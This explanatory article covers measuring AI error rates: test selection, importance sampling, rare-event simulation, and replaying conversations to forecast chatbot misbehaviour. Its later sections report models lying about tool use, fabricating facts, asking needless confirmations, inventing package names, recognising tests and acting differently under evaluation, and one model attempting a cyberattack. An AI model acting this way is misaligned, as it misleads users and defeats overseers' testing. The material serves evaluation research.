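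- Simple random sampling found 15.
- Stratified sampling found 38. It sorts the pool into ten groups by the clue, then draws at random within each group, taking more from large groups and from those where the clue varies most.
- Sampling in proportion to one minus the confidence found 70.
- DeepEST found 81.

The methods ranked differently for estimating accuracy. Stratified sampling was among the best three methods in 22 of 24 comparisons, and DeepEST was never among them. Sampling in proportion to the clue was usually the best compromise between finding errors and estimating accuracy.

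One method chose a group with probability proportional to its total suspicion and then drew an input from it at random. Its estimates jumped whenever it drew an input that the classifier had misclassified with high confidence, as the estimate in the example jumps by 95. In three cases its estimates were more precise with 50 labels than with 800.

The nine classifiers were between 57% and 95% accurate, so errors weren't rare. A clue is more useful when errors are rare, but there are then also fewer errors to correct a wrong estimate.

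In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) repeated the comparison on 17 language models trained to classify program code. The table shows median results for 200 labels, again with confidence as the clue. KCenterHT is a form of stratified sampling that spreads its groups across the whole range of the clue.

| Task | Random: errors found, typical error of estimate | DeepEST | KCenterHT |
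|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting copied functionality | 41, 2.5 points | 76, 5.6 points | 42, 1.9 points |
| Detecting technical debt | 80, 3.4 points | 102, 8.2 points | 80, 2.8 points |
| Detecting security flaws | 77, 3.4 points | 95, 8.5 points | 76, 3.1 points |

DeepEST ranked first at finding errors across all the tasks and sample sizes, but its estimates were only as good as those from about 30 to 40 random labels. KCenterHT gave the best estimates but found no more errors than random sampling. A developer who wants both to find errors and to get a good estimate may do better with a method that compromises between the two, or by setting aside some random labels for the estimate.

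The formula used to correct the estimate also matters. The usual one divides each error by its chance of selection, then divides the sum by the size of the pool. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead, which introduces a little bias but keeps the estimated error rate between 0 and 1. Asgari and colleagues applied both to the same sampling method on the copied-functionality task and found that the Hájek estimator didn't always help. It reduced the estimate's typical error from 35 percentage points to 6 with one clue, but raised it from 4.8 points to 6.8 with confidence as the clue.

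Choosing which test inputs to label, also called *active testing*, requires a different signal for language models that write out their answers. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported low-error estimates for large models. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted that method to written answers and found that it no longer beat random sampling. The method used a smaller model to estimate which questions were difficult. When the smaller model was confident in an answer and the larger one was not, the question was unlikely to be selected and received a very large weight if it was.

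To solve this, they used the smaller model to group the questions and divide the labels among the groups. The model answers each question ten times, and questions whose answers differ in meaning are grouped separately from those with consistent answers. A group's share of the labels depends on its size and on how consistent its answers are. The developer then picks questions to label at random within each group, so every question in a group has the same weight. This saved an average of 22.9% of the labels, so about 77 were enough where 100 had been needed. The saving is modest, but the method is much less likely to make the estimate worse.

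### Could generated inputs be reweighted too?

The same correction could in principle turn generated failures into an error rate. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of an input *x* in use, *q*(*x*) its probability under the generator, and *e*(*x*) equal to 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. The error rate in use is

Σ *p*(*x*) *e*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *e*(*x*)

The right-hand side is an average over the generator's inputs, with each failure weighted by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), a method called importance sampling. A failure that the generator produces a thousand times as often as it occurs in use has a weight of 1/1,000. In the pool example, *p* was 1 in 10,000 for every input, and the developer had chosen *q*.

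In the postcode example, the machine misread 80% of the generated barred sevens, and barred sevens make up one in 5,000 digits on real envelopes. If the generator produces the various shapes of barred seven in the same proportions as they occur in the post, each generated seven has a weight of 1/5,000, and the weighted error rate is 0.8/5,000, or one digit in 6,250. That figure covers only errors on barred sevens, because the generator never draws anything else and weighting can't account for errors on digits it never draws.

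A search-based generator usually supplies neither number. Nobody knows the probability that a particular image will occur in use. A generative model can score how typical an image looks, but DAIV's score, for example, classed unreadable digits as valid and readable ones as invalid. The chance *q* that DeepJanus outputs a given image of a 5 depends on every random change and every choice in its search, so calculating it would mean adding up the probabilities of all the routes by which the program could have reached that image.

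The ideal sampler for estimating an error rate would return only failures, as a search does, so that property alone isn't the problem. The sampler would return each failure as often as it occurs among the errors in use, and every failure would have the same weight, equal to the error rate. But building that sampler requires knowing the error rate in advance. A thousand failures from a search could look much like a thousand from the ideal sampler, but only the sampler's failures could be used for an estimate, because the probability of drawing each one is known.

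### Rare-event simulation

A developer can obtain both probabilities if they write down how the test inputs are drawn. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues did this in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) for a simulated car on a two-kilometre stretch of highway with five other vehicles. A scenario consists of the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, plus 404 numbers that control how the other drivers behave. The researchers specified a distribution for the starting conditions and learned one for driver behaviour from recordings of real traffic, and the two distributions together give *p*.

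They found *q* with the cross-entropy method. The program simulates a batch of scenarios, shifts the sampling distribution towards the most dangerous ones, and repeats. It measures danger by the shortest time to a collision at current speeds. Under the learned distribution, the car was boxed in and the vehicles behind it were about 20% faster. Because *q* is still an explicit distribution, the program can calculate *p*/*q* for every scenario.

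Sampling from the learned distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation, but the gain in precision was smaller. For the rarest event in one experiment, 100,000 weighted simulations gave a probability of 20 in a million, with a standard error of 9 in a million. The same number of ordinary simulations gave 20 with a standard error of 14, and 1.3 million ordinary simulations gave 12 with a standard error of 3. The weighted simulations were therefore about as precise as 160,000 to 250,000 ordinary ones. But with the paper's settings, learning the sampling distribution took another 500,000 simulations, so the method would save simulations only for rarer events or if developers could reuse the distribution.

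The results for the car that steered from camera images were more worrying. The weighted estimates were 33% to 56% lower than the ordinary ones at all four danger thresholds. These four comparisons aren't independent, because they share the same simulations, and the largest difference was about 2.5 standard errors. Still, one would expect this pattern if *q* rarely produced some dangerous scenarios that are fairly common under *p*. Most samples would miss those scenarios and underestimate the risk, like the 81% of samples in the pool example. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger for language models, where such gaps in coverage can make the weights extremely large and the estimate useless even though failures have become more frequent.

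One way to limit the weights is to draw some inputs from *p* itself. If a share λ of them comes from *p*, the combined probability is at least λ*p*, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. With a share of 20%, an unexpected error can count at most five times as much as it would in a random sample. DeepEST's random choices provide this kind of limit for the remaining pool.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used this protection to measure the error rates of language models that rarely fail. Their inputs were arithmetic problems made from templates with blanks for names and numbers. Every combination of values was equally likely under *p*, and *q* was a table of probabilities for each blank, learned with the cross-entropy method. Errors were highly concentrated. On one template, 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, occurred when a particular fraction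 was 2/7.

In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. On another template, it needed 4 to 16 times fewer, depending on how many answers the model voted over. The researchers left out combinations of model and template with too few observed failures, so the results provide little evidence about the most reliable ones. The error rates also describe questions generated from a template, and real users wouldn't ask about juggling balls with every fraction equally often.

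Language models can also supply both probabilities for their outputs, because they calculate the probability of each word they generate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used these probabilities to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given question with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

For driving, the estimated crash probability depends on how well *p* describes real traffic, as O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. If sudden braking is twice as common on the road as in their model, the weights will be wrong even if the simulator is perfect. The dangerous scenarios may still be useful for repair, and *p* gives a rough order in which to fix them, which a search for any crash does not.

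### No pool, costly labels and changing use

A developer who samples from operational data doesn't have to model *p*, because the pool is already a sample of actual use. This doesn't work until the model is in use, unless the developer can collect similar inputs in advance. That limitation didn't affect the DeepEST and DeepSample experiments, which used existing datasets as their pools.

Every selected input also needs a reliable label, and labelling security flaws in code may take an analyst's time. Asgari and colleagues calculated the clues in only about two and a half minutes per 1,000 inputs, so better selection is worth the effort when experts do the labelling. The number of labels still limits what a small team can measure.

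The estimate holds only for the pool. Even if a developer labelled all 10,000 inputs in the example and counted exactly 100 errors, another 10,000 from the same source would typically contain about ten more or fewer. If the source changes, the difference can be much larger.

In *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023) proposed repeating the sampling only when an automatic check suggests that accuracy has dropped. They tested this on a digit classifier with 1,000 new inputs per round. In the fourth round they swapped the labels of all 2s and 7s, and accuracy fell from 86% to 70%. A check based on the network's internal activity still estimated 87% and did not detect the drop. A check that also used information about which digits belonged on which form estimated 68% and triggered DeepEST, which estimated 71%. After three rounds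 of retraining on the newly labelled inputs, accuracy reached 89%.

Swapping 2s and 7s was certain to break the successful check's rules, though, because those rules placed the two digits on different forms. Swapping 2s with 5s, which shared a form, would have been a harder test. DeepEST also needed labels for 500 of the 1,000 inputs each time, which is practical for digits but not for most tasks that need an expert.

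## Language models tested on invented prompts and on replayed conversations

Serious misbehaviour by a chatbot is rare in ordinary use. In the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, about 14 in every 100,000 of its ChatGPT replies contained disallowed violence, and about five in every 100,000 supported extremist causes. Developers who want to see such failures before release usually write prompts meant to provoke them, have another model write the prompts, or collect real prompts that earlier models answered badly. These tests produce many failures, but they don't show how often users will encounter them.

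The alternative is to have the new model respond to a random sample of past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

### Replaying past conversations

The program picks a user message at random from recent conversations, deletes everything after it, and has the new model write the next reply. For example, a user might have asked GPT-5.2 for a train timetable and then asked how long the journey takes on Sundays. The replay keeps both questions and GPT-5.2's first answer, and GPT-5.4 writes the second answer.

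Another language model, GPT-5, then checks the new reply, using a separate written instruction for each of 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others concern dishonesty, such as GPT-5.4 claiming to have looked up the Sunday trains when it did not. The share of replies that GPT-5 flags is the forecast. After release, GPT-5 checks a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way.

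The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and roughly 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

The same graders produce both the forecast and the outcome, so a close match shows only that the researchers can predict what the graders will report. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 20,000, it would add five per 100,000 to both figures, about the entire reported rate for extremism. OpenAI had validated the graders, but even a few false alarms can distort the measured rate of a very rare behaviour. Some categories also depend on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. A false statement counts as a "fabricated fact" only if that reasoning indicates that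 it is untrue, so a model that wrote down less of its reasoning could look more honest both before and after release.

### How close the forecasts came

The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before they saw the results. They registered a first set on 6 March, before the model's release, then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

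The table shows eight of the 20 behaviours, as rates per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. "Needless confirmation" means that the model asks the user to confirm or clarify something instead of doing the task.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
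| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Of the 20 forecasts, 15 were within a factor of two of the real rate. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have put 13 within that range. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of predicted and real rates across three releases. Some behaviours are always far more common than others, so even a forecast of no change correlates strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing changes.

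The researchers had predicted that the replay would beat this no-change forecast. They scored a forecast *p* against *K* flagged replies out of *N* with the negative log-likelihood,

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count more likely. Averaged over the 20 behaviours, the replay scored no better than the no-change forecast (*p*-value 0.66). Common behaviours dominate this average. The replay gained most on lying about tools, lost about as much on fabricated facts, and lost more on calculator hacking.

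The method beat the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. That is useful in a warning system, although a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change.

### Prompts selected because earlier models failed

Williams and colleagues also compared the replay with Challenging Prompts, one of OpenAI's standard safety tests. It consists of real prompts that led to misbehaviour in the past, so they resemble the photographs of ImageNet-A more than the output of a generator. The researchers treat the test as a strong example of a traditional one. The researchers did not make forecasts from handcrafted prompts.

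The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted seven. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not show a change. Without those three cases, the replay was right in nine of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven.

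Judging by the published rates, the replay predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. Across all 27 cases, including those where little changed, the replay was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The researchers turned the Challenging Prompts results into rates by fitting a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. The replay's forecast for GPT-5.4 was better than the Challenging Prompts forecast in six of the nine categories (*p*-value 0.047). The researchers don't count this as confirming their hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

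### Why some forecasts missed

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. If a behavior's rate in that replay differs from its rate in real use, the replay's software or tools must be responsible, because the model and the users' messages are the same. If the rate differs between replays of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's conversations, the change in conversations is responsible.

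Most of the largest errors came from the software and tools. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their program generated replies slightly differently from ChatGPT and say they have since fixed this. A forecast for a later model would be the best check.

Chance also affects forecasts for the rarest behaviours. If the replay used about 200,000 conversations, the extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 is based on two or three flagged replies.

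Users' requests also change. For the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. More recent conversations might therefore give better forecasts, but the comparison is uncertain because OpenAI also adjusted its models' instructions during those weeks.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and online services, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers used another language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They showed a judge model pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated. At first, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session,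 a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to online services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, though a better judge might still tell them apart.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. With WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

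### How rare a behaviour can the method detect?

The 20 categories cover only known kinds of misbehaviour, so the researchers also ran an automated audit to look for new ones. In a retrospective test, the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 reached users. For GPT-5.4, an audit of 700,000 real conversations found nothing new.

The researchers assume that the audit notices any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour with a rate of one in 35,000 would occur 20 times on average, and the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times is 0.5%. They chose that figure to keep the total risk of a miss below 5% for up to ten new behaviours. (The rule of three gives a limit of one in 233,000, but only if the audit can recognise a behaviour from a single case.)

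This threshold applies to the sample collected after release. By the same calculation, a replay of 200,000 conversations can rule out only behaviours more common than about one in 10,000. On a service that writes 100 million replies a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur nearly 10,000 times a day. The evidence that ten cases are enough is also weak, because the researchers could test the audit on only one new behaviour, calculator hacking.

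### When a model recognises a test

A language model, unlike a digit classifier, may recognise an artificial prompt as a test and respond differently. Its failure on that prompt may then have a different cause from failures in use, even if the failure is valid, realistic and correctly labelled.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to measure how recognisable tests are. A separate copy of the model read finished conversations and classified each as real or a test. It correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the tests in each group, and misclassified 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Tests were often recognisable from exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the misclassified real conversations involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

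That experiment shows what the model can detect when asked. The researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 had written during the original conversations. It stated that it was being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in the two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about how someone might check or grade its work in 62% and 76% of cases, compared with 0.12%. The rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on all three measures.

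In these replays, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. A new model has to continue conversations containing another model's replies, which might seem out of place. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 offer some reassurance, because suspicion of a test appeared in 2.7 of 100,000 replayed replies and 2.2 of 100,000 real ones.

Newer models may be more likely to suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure does not show how often the model acted on the possibility, and the report gives no comparable figure for ordinary use.

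In Anthropic's own audits, reviewers examined the model's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether those choices became better or worse.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a quick experiment, described as tentative, that added one line to a prompt saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed.

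In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during an evaluation. In replications, the model often reasoned without good grounds that its targets were simulated. Developers therefore can't correct test results by assuming that models behave better by a fixed amount when observed.

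### Invented package names

Coding questions allow a direct comparison of generated and real prompts. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malware under such a name. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models 20,163 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and 19,806 questions written by a language model. Each set of questions has two subsets. The table shows what share of the packages named in the answers did not exist.

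| Model | Generated questions | Stack Overflow questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.4% and 6.3% | 1.5% and 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% and 6.2% | 2.7% and 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% and 5.7% | 2.7% and 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6% and 5.1% | 2.0% and 2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.8% and 4.2% | 2.0% and 3.5% |
| All models | 4.8% and 5.4% | 2.3% and 3.1% |

Every model invented more names in response to the generated questions. The ranking of models also changed. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rates on Stack Overflow questions but was highest or tied for highest on generated ones, so a developer could choose a different model depending on which prompts they trusted. (GPT-5.4-mini also gave no usable answer to 31.5% of all prompts, and the ones it answered may not be typical.)

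The official package registries usually show whether a name is real, but the expected answer can still be wrong. Earlier versions of the study counted some correct code as an error because a package's name can differ from the name programmers use to import it. Fixing this and smaller mistakes lowered every model's error rate by about a fifth.

The comparison shows that generated questions produce more invented names than Stack Overflow questions. It doesn't measure the rate for users' own requests, so it doesn't support Churilov's inference that rates on curated questions are lower bounds on what users will see. People often turn to Stack Overflow when they are stuck, while many requests to a coding assistant are probably routine, so users may see lower rates.

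Suppose a model invents 0.5% of the package names it gives when answering routine requests, 2.5% for requests like those on Stack Overflow and 5% for unusual ones. Suppose also that each kind of request leads to the same number of package names. If 60% of requests are routine, 30% resemble Stack Overflow and 10% are unusual, 1.55% of the package names users see will be invented, which is below the supposed lower bound of 2.5%. If the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%, the rate will be 3.1%.

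The measured rates may be too low for other reasons as well. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, and the study missed some ways of installing packages. But the rates could also be too high, because the tested models could not look up packages, and Churilov notes that this ability could eliminate the problem. Replaying real coding conversations and checking each package name against the registries would be a much better guide to what users see.

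### Multiplying a test's failure rate by the number of queries

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, goes further and converts test results into a number of incidents:

expected failures = *Q* × *p̂*

where *Q* is the number of queries and *p̂* is the failure rate in the test. The test used about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at its most predictable setting. Counting harmful answers and failures to refuse, Gemma 3N failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 1.7%. The formula turns these rates into 19,504 and 1,715 incidents per 100,000 queries.

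Repeating the prompts is useful, because a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on another attempt. The formula is also correct if *p̂* is the average failure rate over the queries that users send. But here it is the average over 90 risky prompts, so 19,504 is the expected number of failures only for a service whose users send nothing else. With several kinds of query, the formula should be

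expected failures = *Q* × Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the share of queries of kind *k* and *p*ₖ is the failure rate on them. Suppose one query in 1,000 resembles the test prompts, and a model fails on 19.5% of those and on 0.005% of the rest. Out of 100,000 queries, it will fail on about 20 risky ones and five ordinary ones. The simple formula overestimates the total by a factor of about 800.

A stress test can also favour the model that fails more often overall. Suppose model A fails on 5% of risky queries and 0.001% of ordinary ones, while model B fails on 1% and 0.02%. B looks five times as safe when tested only on risky queries. But if one query in 1,000 is risky, A will fail about six times in 100,000 queries and B about 21 times.

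The same problem appears in real data from GPT-5.4. The next table shows the rates that the simple formula gives when applied to the failure rates on Challenging Prompts, alongside the rates that Williams and colleagues measured in use.

| Category | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Formula's estimate per 100,000 | Measured in use per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 21,000 | 63.4 |
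| Violence | 16.9% | 16,900 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 6,700 | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0 | 4.6 |

The estimate is about 60 times too high for sexual content and more than 1,200 times too high for violence. For the last two categories, it is zero, even though failures occurred. No single conversion factor could correct all five. The graders for the two sets of figures may differ somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

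Collecting more answers to the same prompts doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from using a limited number of prompts. If a model's failure rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average over 90 prompts has a standard error of about three points, even after thousands of answers to each. Treating 9,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of only 0.4 points. When comparing settings, Broadwater avoids this mistake by resampling whole prompts to calculate the uncertainty.

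### Requests that past conversations lack

Written and generated prompts can test requests that a replay is unlikely to contain. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The developer needs to know if a model will help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, even if such requests are very rare. Williams and colleagues recommend tests other than replay for such risks.

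Past conversations are also of little use for testing new abilities. If a developer gives a model access to users' bank accounts for the first time, no earlier conversation shows how people will use that access or what could go wrong. Someone has to imagine what users will request, and testing the model on imperfect guesses is better than not testing it.

Deliberate misuse is another reason to write prompts, because a prompt that nobody used last month may become common once people share it. Invented package names carry a similar risk, since a wrong name may only cause an installation error until an attacker registers it. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, and had sent an earlier list to security teams so they could assess which names an outsider could register. Prompts that produce more invented names are better for finding these risks, even if they overstate how often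 models invent names in ordinary use.

A developer can use a model's failures on invented prompts to estimate how often it will fail in use by measuring how common such requests are, as with the barred sevens on envelopes. This works only if the prompts resemble what users really ask.
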